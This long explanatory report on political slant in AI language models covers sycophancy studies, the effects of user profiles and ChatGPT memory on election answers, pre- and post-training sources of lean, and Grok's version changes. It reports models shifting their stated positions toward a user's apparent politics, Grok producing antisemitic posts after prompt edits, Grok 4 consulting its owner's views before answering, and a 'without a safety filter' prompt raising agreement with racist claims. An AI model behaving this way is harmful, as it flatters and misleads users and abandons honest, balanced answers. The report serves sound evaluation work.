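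A small follow-up experiment raises a bigger problem for the idea that the models' default answers are mostly meant for a liberal academic. Törnberg and Schimmel introduced the asker as an ordinary American, a student doing civics homework or a retiree filling in a mailed survey. If the idea were correct, the answers should have moved well to the right for the retiree, but they hardly moved. On the 30 questions, the models' average distance from Democrats was 0.26 with no introduction, 0.29 for the retiree and 0.72 for the conservative Republican. GPT-5 is a partial exception, since its distance rose from 0.17 to 0.32 for the ordinary American.

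The eight-to-one ratio doesn't settle the matter either, because the models had little room to move left. In the invented example above, a model that moves from "some" to "a great deal" gets no closer to Democrats, because they disagree among themselves and no single answer matches them all. A move from "some" to "not much" brings it 0.13 closer to Republicans. The shares of questions are similarly limited, since a model that starts at 70–77% can gain at most 23–30 points. The progressive introduction added 10–17 points, roughly half of what was available. The conservative one removed 28–62 of the 70–77 points, roughly three fifths. Relative to the room available, the two introductions had about equally strong effects.

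Törnberg and Schimmel discuss the ceiling and point out that the models with the strongest default lean moved furthest to the right (a correlation of 0.80). They argue that a model with a fixed ideology should have resisted. But a model that starts further left has further to go to reach the same end point, and six models are very few for a correlation. The result counts against the idea that training has made models resist conservative users in particular. But it can't show whether the lean comes from flattering researchers or has another cause and gives way when a conservative asks.

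A model could also take "As a conservative Republican, I want your view" as an instruction to answer like a conservative, and the researchers accept that this almost certainly contributes to the rightward shift. The Heritage Foundation introduction is a cleaner test because it states only where the asker works. It also moved the answers to the right, though by less.

The experiment is convincing evidence that a model's stated positions depend on who seems to be asking, but much weaker evidence about where the default lean comes from. Törnberg and Schimmel themselves call that lean real. They add that the Political Compass Test should, if anything, hide it, because agreement counts as right-wing on 36 propositions and left-wing on only 20, so a model that tends to agree would score to the right. A builder whose users are anonymous should still expect these models to lean left on questions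 like Pew's.

### When the model has a profile of the user

Most people don't state their party before asking a question, but a product may store facts about them and pass these to the model. Fu, Meng and colleagues (2026) tested a similar setup in *How Identity and Opinion Shape Political Sycophancy in LLMs*. They asked 13 models to comment, in up to 200 words, on short news items that contained evidence for both sides of a policy question. In some runs, the system prompt described the user as belonging to one of nine political types and told the model not to mention this. Three models, two of them among the 13 tested, then rated each comment from −10 (left) to +10 (right).

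All 13 models moved towards the side that the description suggested, although the user had expressed no opinion. Kimi K2.5 and GLM-4.7 moved the most, by up to 9 points to the right for right-leaning users and up to 7 points to the left for left-leaning ones. These shifts are far more even than the eight-to-one ratio in the Amsterdam experiment, as one would expect if that ratio arose largely because the models had little room to move further left. The exact figures are somewhat uncertain, because human ratings of 100 comments agreed only moderately with the judge models' ratings (a correlation of 0.63).

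Fu and colleagues also had users argue for one side without describing themselves. The models most affected by a description tended to be the least affected by an argument. Llama 3.3 70B was among the least affected by a description but responded more strongly than any other model to a stated opinion. Kimi K2.5 moved away from the user's stated opinion. A builder who tests for sycophancy only by having users state their views could therefore choose a model that adapts heavily to users' profiles.

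Profile effects are also harder for a user to notice. A user who has argued for rent control may suspect flattery when the reply supports it, but one who has only filled in an account page has no particular reason to. The judge models marked comments as leaving out one side's facts in 9% of cases with no information about the user, 20% with a description of the user and 28% with a stated opinion.

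Longer conversations give the user more room to influence the model. In *Measuring Opinion Bias and Sycophancy via LLM-based Persuasion*, Nogueira, Bonás and colleagues (2026) ran five-turn conversations in Brazilian Portuguese between 13 assistants and a simulated user, on 38 topics that included abortion, the death penalty and Brazil's recent presidents. When the user kept asking for the assistant's opinion, the median assistant took whichever side the user was on in 50% of topics. When the user argued without ever asking for an opinion, the figure rose to 79%. A questionnaire would not detect this because it has no second turn in which the model could change its answer.

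### Changes in language, wording and answer format

These experiments all gave the model some information about the user's politics. *Navigating the digital spectrum* instead varied features of a test that have no political content. It gave the Political Compass Test to eight open-weight models from Google's Gemma 3 and Alibaba's Qwen 3 families, each under 300 combinations of conditions. These conditions included the language (14 in all), the wording of the instructions, and the labels and order of the answers. Rather than rely on single replies, the researchers measured the probability the model gave each of the four answers.

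Language was one of the strongest influences, often shifting scores by 0.5 to 0.8 points on a scale from −10 to +10, or about 3–4% of the scale's width. GPT-5's score shifted by 38% of the width of its scale for a conservative asker. The comparison is rough, because the two studies tested different models and scored the questionnaire differently, but it suggests that who is asking affects the score far more than translation does.

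Some features had large effects on particular questions. One version of the prompt told the model to accept each statement's premise "without applying a safety filter". In an English test that let the models write out an answer first, this raised agreement with a statement about racial superiority by 1.32 steps on a four-step scale. The order of the answers can matter too. A model that always picks the first option would score 4.36 points towards authoritarianism, whatever the statements were. The researchers cancelled this effect by also running the test with the order reversed.

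After all this averaging, the larger models still leaned left and libertarian. The largest Gemma model gave left-leaning answers to 71% of the economic propositions, where chance would give 50%. The smallest Gemma model scored close to the centre, with its answers pointing left exactly half the time on both the economic and the social questions, as they would if it were guessing. A score near the centre can therefore come from a model that is too weak to respond to the questions at all, rather than from one with moderate views.

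The 300 combinations show that a model's answers can vary from one wording to the next and still fall mostly on one side. Stanford HAI's *Can AI Hold Consistent Values?* (2024) describes an earlier study that put 8,000 questions to several models and found them less consistent on controversial topics such as euthanasia than on uncontroversial ones. The study's first author, Jared Moore, went too far in saying that one can't really call a model biased if its answers change when someone rephrases or translates the question.

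### The effect of the task

The kind of text a user requests can also change a model's choices. In *LLMs Contain Multitudes*, Trhlik, O'Flynn and colleagues (2026) had five models choose between two options more than 1.2 million times. The models made each choice either with no context or while working on a news article, a Reddit post, a school essay or a video script. Some choices were between countries, such as which of two is more democratic or has the more interesting culture. Others were between outcomes, such as saving a life or receiving a sum of money.

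Changing the task significantly altered Llama 3.3 70B's choices between countries in 37% of comparisons, compared with 10% for rewording the prompt and 5% for changing the setting that controls randomness. Claude Sonnet 4.6 was the most sensitive of the five models, with significant changes between tasks in 55% of comparisons. All five ranked countries of the Global South higher than usual when writing a video script, and countries of the Global North higher when they had no context. A prompt without a task therefore gave results near one end of each model's range, although researchers often treat such a prompt as neutral.

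The broad order of the models' preferences hardly changed, and saving a life ranked above receiving money in every task. But the monetary value that a model's choices implied for one human life typically varied by a factor of 1.89 between tasks.

None of these choices was about parties or legislation, so the study is only indirect evidence on political slant. The Swedish writing test, in which Grok argued both for and against a third legal gender, is more direct. Both results suggest that someone building a tool for writing news scripts can't rely on a model's questionnaire score.

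### ChatGPT users before the midterms

All of these experiments used invented users. The Algorithms+Elections Project's *What does ChatGPT say about the election?* (2026) reports a test at Princeton University with real ones. In the four days before the November 2026 US midterm elections, the team recruited 160 ChatGPT users in Texas, Ohio, Michigan, Iowa and Maine, which all had competitive Senate races. The participants installed a browser extension that used their own accounts to send ChatGPT questions about the candidates' positions, the current administration, local election news and whom to vote for.

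ChatGPT's memory feature uses a person's earlier conversations to tailor its replies. The extension sent ChatGPT each question twice with memory on and twice with it off. Two models, one from Anthropic and one from OpenAI, then rated every answer from −3 (favours the Democratic side) to +3 (favours the Republican side), with no indication of which answers had used memory. ChatGPT's answers to the same question also vary by chance, so the team estimated that variation from pairs of answers with the same memory setting and subtracted it.

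Memory made a small but detectable difference. Answers with and without it differed by 0.12 standard deviations more than chance variation would produce, or roughly 0.1 points on the seven-point scale. On average, memory moved answers 0.10 standard deviations towards the user's own party. Participants told the researchers which party they supported, but the researchers never passed this on to ChatGPT, so any information it had about a person's politics came from their account and earlier chats.

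The judges found a recommendation to vote for a particular candidate in only 2 of 576 answers to the questions about whom to vote for, both with memory on, so a test that looked only for endorsements would have found almost nothing. The slant seems to have come from what the answers emphasized, since the team found no substantial differences in tone or sources. Tameez (2026), in *What does ChatGPT say about the election?*, quotes the team's finding that answers with memory were 3% shorter and cited government websites slightly less often.

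Some differences were much larger than the average. A Democrat in Michigan who cared most about protecting democracy got an answer rated 0 with memory off. With memory on, the answer recommended the Democratic candidate and was rated −3. A Republican in Ohio who cared most about the cost of prescription drugs got an answer rated −1.5 with memory off and 0 with it on. In the Ohio case, memory moved the answer towards the user's party by removing a slant towards the other one, so adapting to a user doesn't always make an answer less balanced. The team chose to show these two examples, and with only two answers per setting, some of each difference may be chance.

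The average effect is far smaller than the effect of a sentence about the user's party in the Amsterdam experiment. That is unsurprising, because few people's chat histories contain anything as clear as "conservative Republican". The two tests also used different models and questions, and the Princeton results are preliminary. They may also understate the full effect of personalisation, because a chatbot can often see the user's name and approximate location even with memory off.

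### What a builder needs to test

A published slant score describes how a model answered one set of prompts, usually from an asker with no name, history or party. How well it predicts a product's behaviour depends on what the product adds to the prompt. If the charity's ballot app from the earlier example sends only the question, the text of the measure and the cost estimate, the prompt contains few clues to the resident's politics, and a published test is a reasonable first guide. If the app also sends the resident's age, neighbourhood and past questions, the charity needs to test the app with that information included.

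The charity could test this by asking the same question with several different profiles and repeating each version many times. As in the Princeton audit, differences between profiles matter only if they are larger than the differences between repeats. The charity should also test some longer conversations in which the resident argues for one side. If it wants every resident to get the same explanation, the simplest remedy is to leave the profile out.

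Rewriting the system prompt may not be enough to stop a model's answers from shifting with the user. Builders of partisan products such as Arya can use the prompt to give a model a political character. Fu and colleagues found that such a character shifts the model's starting point, but accounted for at most 1.3% of the variation in how far a user's identity or opinion then moved the answers.

The number of answers the charity needs also depends on the size of the shift it wants to detect. A few dozen would be enough to reveal a shift as large as the one for the conservative Republican. To detect a difference of 0.10 standard deviations reliably, it would need about 1,600 answers for each version, by the usual rule of thumb for comparing two averages.

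## Seven models before and after post-training

The Amsterdam experiment could not show where a model's default lean comes from. Researchers can get closer to an answer when a company releases both a base model and the chat model made from it, because any difference between the two must come from post-training. *It's the humans, not the data*, a May 2026 paper by Stuart Bladon and Brinnae Bent of Duke University, compared seven such pairs to test the common assumption that models inherit their biases from pre-training text. Feng and colleagues had supported that assumption in 2023 by tracing the effects of slanted text into classifiers. Bladon and Bent asked the models about disputes between countries, and six of the seven moved towards the side of their developer's country or region during post-training.

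### Which country acted more justifiably?

The models came from Mistral in France, Meta and Google in the United States, and Alibaba, Baichuan, Zhipu and 01.AI in China. Bladon and Bent wrote 79 short accounts of disputes between two countries, leaving the countries' names blank. In one, a military aircraft from the first country enters the second country's airspace, the second shoots it down, and they disagree about whether the pilot had made a navigation error. The researchers filled the blanks with each of the 28 possible pairs of eight countries and ran the test in English, French and Chinese.

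For each account, the researchers asked which country had acted more justifiably and, separately, which had acted less justifiably. A model that favours China should name China in the first answer and the other country in the second. Only 31 of the 79 accounts produced this reversal reliably, and the main results come from those. They also swapped the order of the countries, since some models tend to pick the first option.

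They measured the probability the model gave to each of the two permitted answers, "A" and "B", rather than counting replies. They then converted the two probabilities to log-odds, the natural logarithm of their ratio. If a model gives China 80% and the other country 20%, the odds are 4 to 1 and the log-odds are ln 4, or about 1.39. Zero means no preference, a negative score means the model favours the other country, and each extra point multiplies the odds by about 2.7.

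Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 changed the most. Its base model scored −0.15, which converts to odds of e^−0.15, or 0.86 to 1, of choosing China. That is a 46% chance, too close to even to count as a preference. The chat model scored +2.91, which converts to odds of 18 to 1, or a 95% chance. Post-training raised the odds about 21-fold. The table gives the English results for all seven pairs.

| Model | Developer's country | Base model | Chat model | Chat model's odds |
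|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 | China | −0.15 | +2.91 | 18 to 1 for China |
| Baichuan 2 | China | −0.25 | +0.17 | 1.2 to 1 for China |
| GLM 4 | China | −1.47 | −0.10 | 1.1 to 1 against China |
| Yi 1.5 | China | −0.47 | −0.72 | 2.1 to 1 against China |
| Llama 3 | United States | about −0.2 | −0.96 | 2.6 to 1 against China |
| Gemma 4 | United States | about −0.25 | −1.01 | 2.7 to 1 against China |
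| Mistral 7B | France | −0.73 | −2.77 | 16 to 1 against China |

### How much the seven pairs can prove

Yi, from 01.AI, is the exception to the pattern. Six out of seven is weak evidence, because if each model's direction were a coin toss, a result at least this lopsided would turn up one time in eight. Only Qwen ended clearly on China's side. Unusually, GLM's base model already had strong preferences between countries, which post-training reduced. Bladon and Bent suspect that Zhipu had trained it on some instructions before releasing it.

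For the three Western models, moving towards the developer's side means only moving away from China. In English, Mistral's chat model scored −1.46, or more than 4 to 1 against France, its developer's home country. Of the three languages, it favoured France only in French, where it scored +0.45, or about 1.6 to 1.

Five of the other six models also favoured France when prompted in French, and Gemma's score of +0.57 was higher than Mistral's, so Mistral's preference may not come from its being a French model. Mistral's score changed more between languages than the other models' scores did, but the size of that change is uncertain. In English, Mistral put only 9% of its probability on the two permitted answers, against 60% in French, so its English score describes a small and possibly unusual part of what it would have written.

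The result for Qwen is much firmer, since both the base and the chat model put about 99% of their probability on "A" or "B". The chat model's preference was strongest in disputes about sovereignty and weakest in those about technology exports, but it was no stronger in politically charged disputes as a group than in more routine ones, such as those over borders and trade. Qwen favoured China most when the opponent was a rich Western-aligned country. Its odds of favouring China were 77 to 1 when the opponent was the United States but only about 2 to 1 when it was Indonesia. When the researchers invented countries, Qwen favoured the Chinese-sounding Zhaodong most and the English-sounding Bretherland least, so it can't have been relying only on facts about real countries. Telling Qwen to answer as neutrally as possible cut its odds on the "more justifiable" question from 22 to 1 to about 4 to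 1.

Qwen's preference also depended heavily on the format. When it could write a sentence or two of reasoning before answering, its log-odds fell to +0.84, and its final choices split almost evenly between China and the other countries. Under the same conditions, Zhipu's GLM went from near neutral to about 12 to 1 against China. The 18 to 1 figure is therefore relevant to a product that asks for a one-word verdict, such as a tool that labels news reports, but it would poorly predict the essays Qwen writes.

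The comparison shows that post-training can create a preference that the test did not detect in the base model, but not that pre-training text is harmless. The researchers acknowledge that a base model may have absorbed a preference that a forced choice fails to bring out. The accounts also left out Taiwan, Xinjiang and Tiananmen, where one would expect Chinese state media to have the most influence.

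The Chinese state-media experiment described earlier is good evidence that pre-training affects a model's political opinions. Waight and colleagues trained versions of a model on different Chinese texts, then put every version through ordinary English-language post-training, and the versions still gave different answers. When asked whether China is an autocracy, the version trained on general web text answered yes. The version trained on articles scripted by the state answered no and cited the "people's democracy". A version trained on other state-controlled news on similar topics and dates described the system as a hybrid, so the scripted articles had an effect beyond that of Chinese news in general.

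### Descriptions of 3,991 political figures

In a larger study, *Large Language Models Reflect the Ideology of Their Creators*, Buyl, Rogiers and colleagues (2024) looked for political differences between finished models without asking them to take sides. They asked 19 models to describe 3,991 political figures. The Ghent University-led team published the final version in *npj Artificial Intelligence* in 2026.

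The researchers first gave each model a plain request, such as "Tell me about Edward Snowden". They then pasted the reply into a new conversation with the same model and asked what the writer probably thought of the person, on a scale from "very negative" to "very positive". They did this in each of the six official UN languages that the model supports: Arabic, Chinese, English, French, Russian and Spanish. They had also tagged each figure by the causes that person supported or opposed, to compare how warmly each model described groups such as environmentalists or nationalists.

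Ratings differed clearly by region. Where American models in English and Chinese models in Chinese differed most, the American models gave higher ratings mostly to Hong Kong opposition politicians and Chinese human rights activists, and the Chinese models mostly to Soviet, North Korean, Russian and Chinese leaders. Western models in general gave higher ratings to figures associated with equality, minority groups and human rights.

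Language had a similar effect. The English, French and Spanish descriptions favoured much the same causes. Descriptions in Chinese were less favourable to China's critics, and those in Russian were less favourable to the West. A local developer and a local language together produced larger differences than either did alone.

Models from the same country differed too. Google's Gemini described figures who supported progressive causes more favourably than xAI's Grok did, while Grok was more favourable to those who stood for national sovereignty and economic self-reliance. In China, Alibaba's Qwen was relatively more favourable to figures concerned with sustainability and disadvantaged groups, and Baidu's model to those associated with central planning. Buyl and colleagues suggest that Baidu targets the domestic market and Alibaba an international one.

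That suggestion is reasonable, but the study can't show what any company intended. The researchers did not try to identify causes, because most developers disclose too little about how they build their models. One of their results also fits badly with the title. The OpenAI and Anthropic models resembled Grok more than they resembled Gemini, and few people would conclude from this that the three companies share a political outlook. The Washington Post's test of newer versions put Gemini and OpenAI's model in the opposite order.

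Another weakness is that each model scored its own descriptions. Two models could write equally favorable paragraphs and still get different scores because one counts "controversial" as criticism and the other doesn't.

Teuken is the only model with a documented political aim. A German consortium designed it to reflect European values better than English-centred models do. Its French and Spanish descriptions were outliers on the progressive side. This is consistent with the aim having succeeded, but a different mix of European text could have had the same effect without anyone choosing a political outcome. Tijl De Bie, one of the Ghent researchers, says in Dolan (2026), *AI models tend to reflect the political ideologies of their creators*, that the effects may be fairly small in isolation and matter mainly because so many people use these models.

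### Sixty issues in English and Chinese

The Ghent results don't show whether the developer or the language matters more. Lim and Röttger (2026), in *Bias in the East, Bias in the West*, compared the two directly. They drew 30 issues about the United States from Chinese news and 30 about China from American news, including gun violence, the American plan to annex Greenland and Xi Jinping's approach to governance. Two American and two Chinese models then each answered 36,000 prompts, writing letters, reports, stories and other texts about each issue in both languages. An AI judge labelled the texts on a scale from "only pro" to "only con". The table shows the percentage labelled "only pro".

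| Model | China issues, English | China issues, Chinese | US issues, English | US issues, Chinese |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 6.0 | 22.1 | 10.2 | 18.5 |
| Llama 3.3 | 7.0 | 16.7 | 10.7 | 15.8 |
| DeepSeek V3 | 10.9 | 30.2 | 6.1 | 11.1 |
| Qwen 3 | 6.3 | 29.5 | 4.1 | 9.2 |

On China issues, GPT-4o-mini wrote one-sidedly positive texts twice as often in Chinese as DeepSeek did in English. A builder who rejects Chinese models to avoid pro-China answers may therefore still get them from an American model when users write in Chinese.

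Lim and Röttger compared the effects of language and model origin across all 60 issues using the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which is zero when two sets of labels have the same distribution and grows as they differ. Changing the language produced an average divergence of 0.0663, and changing from American to Chinese models produced 0.0559. The difference is statistically significant but not large. Language mattered more on many China issues, including Xi's approach to governance and the handling of COVID-19, while origin mattered more on several US issues, such as economic policy and American influence in Latin America.

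Every model also wrote more "only pro" texts about American issues when it wrote in Chinese, so some of the language effect isn't specific to China. This increase was about half as large as the increase on China issues for the two American models, and about a quarter as large for the two Chinese models. Much of the American models' apparent shift in favor of China may therefore be a more general tendency to write positively in Chinese, while more of the Chinese models' shift is specific to China.

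Five of Bladon and Bent's seven chat models moved towards China when the prompts were in Chinese, but the base models moved in the same direction, and the average difference between the two groups was well within what chance could produce. If post-training were the main source of this language effect, the chat models should have moved much further. The effect is easier to explain if models learn different associations from Chinese and English text during pre-training. But with only seven pairs of models, the test could easily have missed a real contribution from post-training.

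### Is the left-leaning slant already in the text?

The main result on post-training is about preferences between countries, such as China and Japan. We can infer little from it about whether a model prefers higher or lower taxes, because a left or right slant could have a different source. The simplest explanation for the left lean that many tests find is that the training text leans left.

The best evidence comes from Ceron, Nikolaev and colleagues' *What Is The Political Content in LLMs' Pre- and Post-Training Data?* (2025). They sampled the published training data of three open models (OLMo 3, Falcon 2 and Pythia) and had two other models classify each document as left-leaning, right-leaning or neutral. Around 95% of the pre-training documents were neutral. Among the rest, the ratio of left-leaning to right-leaning documents was between 1.66 and 2.55 to 1. In the example conversations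 used for OLMo 3's first stage of post-training, it was 6.28 to 1.

The researchers then compared the documents with the models' answers on eight policy areas, including migration, welfare and the environment. Where the documents favoured a policy, the models usually did too, with an average correlation of 0.88. OLMo 3's base model already leaned in the same directions as its finished version, though less strongly, which suggests that post-training amplified an existing lean.

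The correlation can't show that a model learned its politics from the particular text it read. The three models' training collections hardly overlap, yet the collections' stances on the eight areas were nearly identical, with an average correlation of 0.96. A model's answers would therefore match another model's training data almost as well as its own. The AI classifiers could also have a slant, although a separate count based on the known leanings of news outlets pointed the same way. The similarity between the collections is more useful to builders because it offers a simple explanation for why models from unrelated companies lean alike.

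### Human raters and reward models

The older explanation is that models get their political lean from the people who rate answers during post-training. Santurkar, Durmus and colleagues found early support for it in *Whose Opinions Do Language Models Reflect?* (2023), the Stanford comparison with American surveys, where the base models were further to the right than the feedback-trained ones.

The feedback-trained text-davinci-003 matched both younger and older Americans less closely than the base model davinci did, so "raters made the models liberal" is too simple a summary. On a scale where 1 is a perfect match, davinci scored 0.810 with Americans aged 18–29 and 0.779 with those over 65, while text-davinci-003 scored 0.690 and 0.673. The gap between the two age groups also shrank. The likely reason is that post-training makes a model give the same answer nearly every time, whereas people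 in any real group disagree.

Later work casts doubt on ratings as the main cause. *Value Drifts* (Bhatia, Nayak and colleagues, 2025) tested models repeatedly during post-training, which usually begins with example conversations and continues with pairs of better and worse answers. Models picked up most of their stances from the example conversations, often within the first tenth of that stage. The pairs changed those stances less, because the better and worse answers in standard datasets tend to express nearly the same values.

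Preference training still raised the share of supportive answers by 2 to 18 percentage points on immigration and by 1 to 27 points on climate change, depending on the method. The ratings used in that training, from the UltraFeedback dataset, came from GPT-4 rather than people. The experiment therefore shows that a common form of preference training has a limited effect on values, but it doesn't rule out a larger effect from the human raters whom large providers employ.

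Providers usually train a reward model on a limited number of human comparisons, then use it to score answers automatically during training. This scoring can introduce its own slant. In *On the Relationship between Truth and Political Bias in Language Models*, Fulay, Brannon and colleagues (2024) gave three publicly available reward models 13,855 pairs of left- and right-leaning statements. All three scored the left-leaning statements higher on average, but on taxation they scored the right-leaning statements higher.

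The researchers then trained their own reward models only to prefer true statements to false ones, using material such as science questions and facts from Wikipedia, and removed the little political content they found. In 11 of 12 cases, the resulting models still preferred left-leaning statements. The preference was strong on climate change, where one side's statements may conflict more often with the science. It was also strong on labour unions, where that explanation is less convincing. Differences in writing style did not explain most of the preference either.

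One possible source is the base model. *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* (Christian, Thompson and colleagues, 2026) examined ten leading reward models built on Meta's Llama or Google's Gemma. When prompted for the greatest thing ever in one word, a Llama-based model gave its highest scores to versions of "Freedom" and a Gemma-based one to versions of "Love", although the same developer had trained both on the same ratings. Across many prompts, the Llama group scored words about individual achievement higher, while the Gemma group scored words about relationships higher. The base models showed the same difference before they were trained as reward models.

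"Freedom" and "love" don't belong to the left or the right, so this is evidence of how values can pass into a reward model, not of a partisan slant. But it makes pre-training and post-training harder to treat as separate stages, because a provider can hire a perfectly balanced group of raters and still get a reward model with preferences that came from pre-training.

### Learning from another model's answers

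Many developers save money by training a new model on answers written by an older one. If the older model leans left, the new one may copy the lean. Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026) found in *How Does Post-Training Shape LLM Value Preferences?* that this may happen even when the answers have nothing to do with politics.

The researchers trained versions of a Llama model to answer survey questions as the majority of either Democrats or Republicans did. These "teachers" then answered 5,000 ordinary questions from a standard test, such as school mathematics problems, and the researchers trained smaller "student" models on the answers. Students of a Democratic teacher agreed with Democrats more than students of a Republican teacher did. The effect appeared with all three sets of ordinary questions and with students from three model families. The teachers had unusually strong preferences, so the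 experiment shows that a slant can spread this way, but not how much of the slant in commercial models came from this process.

Liu and colleagues also trained models on Democratic and Republican answers mixed in different proportions. On the questions used in training, a model sided with the majority party more often than that party's share of the examples would predict. This exaggeration was weaker when the model reasoned before answering. If it also occurs in ordinary conversations, a collection like OLMo 3's, in which 86% of the political documents lean left, could produce a model that is even more one-sided than the collection.

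Imitation can teach a model to avoid having an opinion instead of passing on a particular one. Bhatia's team trained a small Llama model separately on two datasets, neither of which had a political purpose. Training on real users' conversations with GPT-3.5 raised the model's share of neutral answers on immigration by 38 percentage points. Training on synthetic instructions barely raised that share, but it increased the share of supportive answers by 15 points.

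### Deliberate choices by the provider

Some slants are deliberate, and xAI's public changes to Grok are the clearest case. An abrupt change in a model's behaviour on a single topic is also good reason to suspect a deliberate decision. According to Lim and Röttger, DeepSeek's model at first answered questions about Tiananmen Square candidly and later refused them.

Deliberate policy is a poor explanation for why most providers' models lean left. Anthropic's Claude and Gab's Arya both did so in the Washington Post's test, though neither company aims for it. The text collections are the best-supported explanation, because the lean is visible before post-training and in collections that hardly overlap. Example conversations and reward models probably strengthen it. Deliberate policy more plausibly explains differences between providers, especially in what their models refuse to discuss.

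### Choosing a second model

If a builder is unhappy with one provider's slant, switching to another is most likely to help with behaviour set by post-training, such as how readily a model takes a side or how it treats its developer's country. Switching is less likely to remove a lean that comes from text both providers used. This is consistent with the Swedish writing test, where the five models other than Grok took similar positions but differed widely in how often they stayed neutral. Two providers' models may have learned the same imbalance, so agreement between them is weak evidence that an answer is balanced.

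Models from different brands may still have similar training. A small company's model may be a retrained version of Qwen or Llama, or may have been trained on answers from another provider's model. Builders should ask which base model a product uses and which models wrote its training examples, although many providers won't say. They should also repeat any comparison in every language the product offers, because two models that give similar answers in English can give different ones in Chinese.

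A builder with an open-weight model can try to train the slant away. In the experiments with party answers, a second round of training on evenly mixed examples brought even strongly partisan models back to about equal agreement with both parties. Training on pairs of preferred and rejected answers left most of the original partisan preference in place, even when the pairs were balanced. The first method worked on questions that the new examples covered, so a builder would need examples on the issues its users ask about.

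## Grok's change of politics between versions

Providers keep changing models after builders have released products on them. The best-documented political change is in xAI's Grok. In July 2025, a user of the social network X asked Grok to name the biggest threat to Western civilization. It answered "misinformation and disinformation". Elon Musk replied, "Sorry for this idiotic response. Will fix in the morning." According to Brookings' *Is the politicization of generative AI inevitable?*, he released a new version the next day, which answered the same question with "sub-replacement fertility rates", meaning birth rates too low to keep a population stable.

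That exchange is weak evidence about the rest of Grok's answers, since xAI could have changed one reply without changing others. The New York Times tested a wider range of questions.

### Forty-one questions with old and new instructions

The New York Times used 41 political questions from NORC, a research organisation at the University of Chicago. Reporters recreated Grok's earlier behaviour by sending the questions through xAI's API with the system prompts xAI had used on different dates, according to The Decoder's *New York Times says xAI systematically pushed Grok's answers*. By 11 July, xAI's updates had moved the answers to the right on more than half of the questions, particularly those about government and the economy. Answers to about a third had moved to the left, according to FlowingData's *Grok chatbot reflects political bias and Elon Musk's preferences* (2025). Most of these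 were about social issues such as abortion and discrimination.

Of the 41, at least 21 moved to the right and about 14 to the left. If each change had been equally likely to go either way, a split at least as uneven as 21 to 14 would occur about three times in ten, so the count alone is weak evidence of a general move to the right. The breakdown by topic is more informative, and Heise's *Grok AI drifts conservative following Elon Musk's recent "corrections"* reports that the gap between topics grew.

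One question was whether the left or the right had been more violent since 2016. Under its 16 May instructions, Grok replied that it couldn't choose "without neutral statistics". In June, Musk complained publicly after Grok told a user that right-wing violence "tends to be more deadly". The Decoder notes that several studies support that claim. Under the 6 July instructions, which asked for "politically incorrect" answers, Grok replied that the left had been associated with more violent incidents.

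If the reporters used the same underlying model throughout, the instructions alone caused the differences. But xAI replaced Grok 3 with Grok 4 on 9 July, in the middle of the period, and neither The Decoder nor Heise specifies which model the reporters used for each date.

### Which changes could reach other products

Editing the system prompt of the chatbot on X does not necessarily affect products that use Grok through the API, whereas retraining affects every product that uses the new version. xAI says its published prompts are for its chat assistant and the @grok bot on X. The New York Times also asked its questions of "Unprompted Grok", a business version without those instructions, and got much more neutral answers, similar to those of ChatGPT or Gemini.

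xAI placed the best-known incidents of 2025 outside the model. In May, the bot on X kept posting about "white genocide" in South Africa. VentureBeat's *Elon Musk's xAI tries to explain Grok's South African race relations freakout* reproduces the company's explanation, which was that someone had made an "unauthorized modification" to the bot's prompt on 14 May, directing it to give a specific response on a political topic.

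PolitiFact reports that over the 4 July weekend xAI told Grok to assume that media viewpoints were biased and not to shy away from politically incorrect claims. Grok then praised Adolf Hitler and called itself "MechaHitler". xAI apologised and blamed a software update that had been active for 16 hours. The Post Millennial's *Grok apologizes for update that spawned antisemitic racist posts* quotes xAI's statement that the cause was "independent of the underlying language model".

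xAI identified the instructions responsible in a statement that the programmer Willison (2025) copied to his blog. One was to reflect the tone of the post Grok was answering, and another described Grok as "not afraid to offend people who are politically correct". Willison found that the second instruction was missing from the prompt history xAI had published, so anyone using that history to reconstruct Grok's past behaviour could miss important instructions.

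Another problem probably came from the model itself. Grok 4 sometimes searched for Musk's posts before answering questions about abortion, immigration or the Israeli-Palestinian conflict, although nothing in its prompt told it to. Willison's explanation was that Grok could identify xAI as its maker and so used Musk's views as a guide to its own. xAI changed the prompt, but The Decoder's *xAI says Grok 4 is no longer searching for Musk's views* (2025) reports that the company also wrote that "a fix to the underlying model is in the works". A product built on Grok could have had the same problem if it let Grok search X.

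| Date | Change | Kind of change | Effect on products that use the API |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14 May 2025 | Instruction about South Africa | Prompt of the bot on X | None expected |
| 4–6 July 2025 | Instructions about media bias and "politically incorrect" claims | Prompt | None expected |
| 7 July 2025 | Update that led to the antisemitic posts | Software and instructions around the bot | None expected |
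| 9 July 2025 | Grok 4 replaced Grok 3 in the chatbot | New model | Affected builders who moved to Grok 4 |
| Day after Musk's complaint | New answer about Western civilization | Unknown | Unknown |
| 11–15 July 2025 | Instructions about the media and Musk's views | Prompt | None expected |
| After 13 July 2025 | Promised fix for Grok 4 | Retraining, if xAI carried it out | Unknown |
| 15 May 2026 | Requests for older models sent to Grok 4.3 | Different model | Changed without any edit by the builder |

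Brookings considers fine-tuning the most likely cause of Grok's rightward move. For July 2025, the evidence fits prompt edits better, because the New York Times reproduced changes by swapping prompts and because an overnight fix leaves little time for retraining. Neither point rules out some retraining as well. xAI's records can't settle the question. Its *Release Notes* list no new Grok language model between Grok 4 in July 2025 and Grok 4.1 Fast in November, but they also omit the launch of Grok 4.3, so a missing entry is weak evidence that no model was released. xAI also reveals very little about training, and Stanford CRFM's *xAI Transparency Report* gave it zero for disclosing how it acquires data.

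### Conservative on one quiz, liberal on another

Brookings gave seven chatbots the Political Compass Test and a 16-question version of Pew's political typology quiz. The researchers asked each question three times, each time in a new chat, and entered the most frequent answer. They copied the wording of a 2024 study by David Rozado so they could compare their results with his.

Grok moved noticeably to the right on the Political Compass after Rozado's study, but on Pew's quiz it came out as an "establishment liberal", which is on the left side of Pew's scale. The other mainstream chatbots still leaned left when they answered, so Grok's move doesn't seem to be part of a general trend.

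One possible explanation is the topic differences in the New York Times test, since quizzes with different mixes of economic and social questions can give different totals. The format may also have contributed. A Grok 4 prompt reproduced in *Don't Change My View* (2025) allowed the chatbot to ignore restrictions when a subjective political question forced "a certain format or partisan response". Brookings used forced choice in the chat apps, so its results may reflect how Grok handled that instruction as well as its politics. Whatever the cause, a builder could have reached the opposite conclusion about the same chatbot by choosing a different quiz.

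### Later versions of Grok

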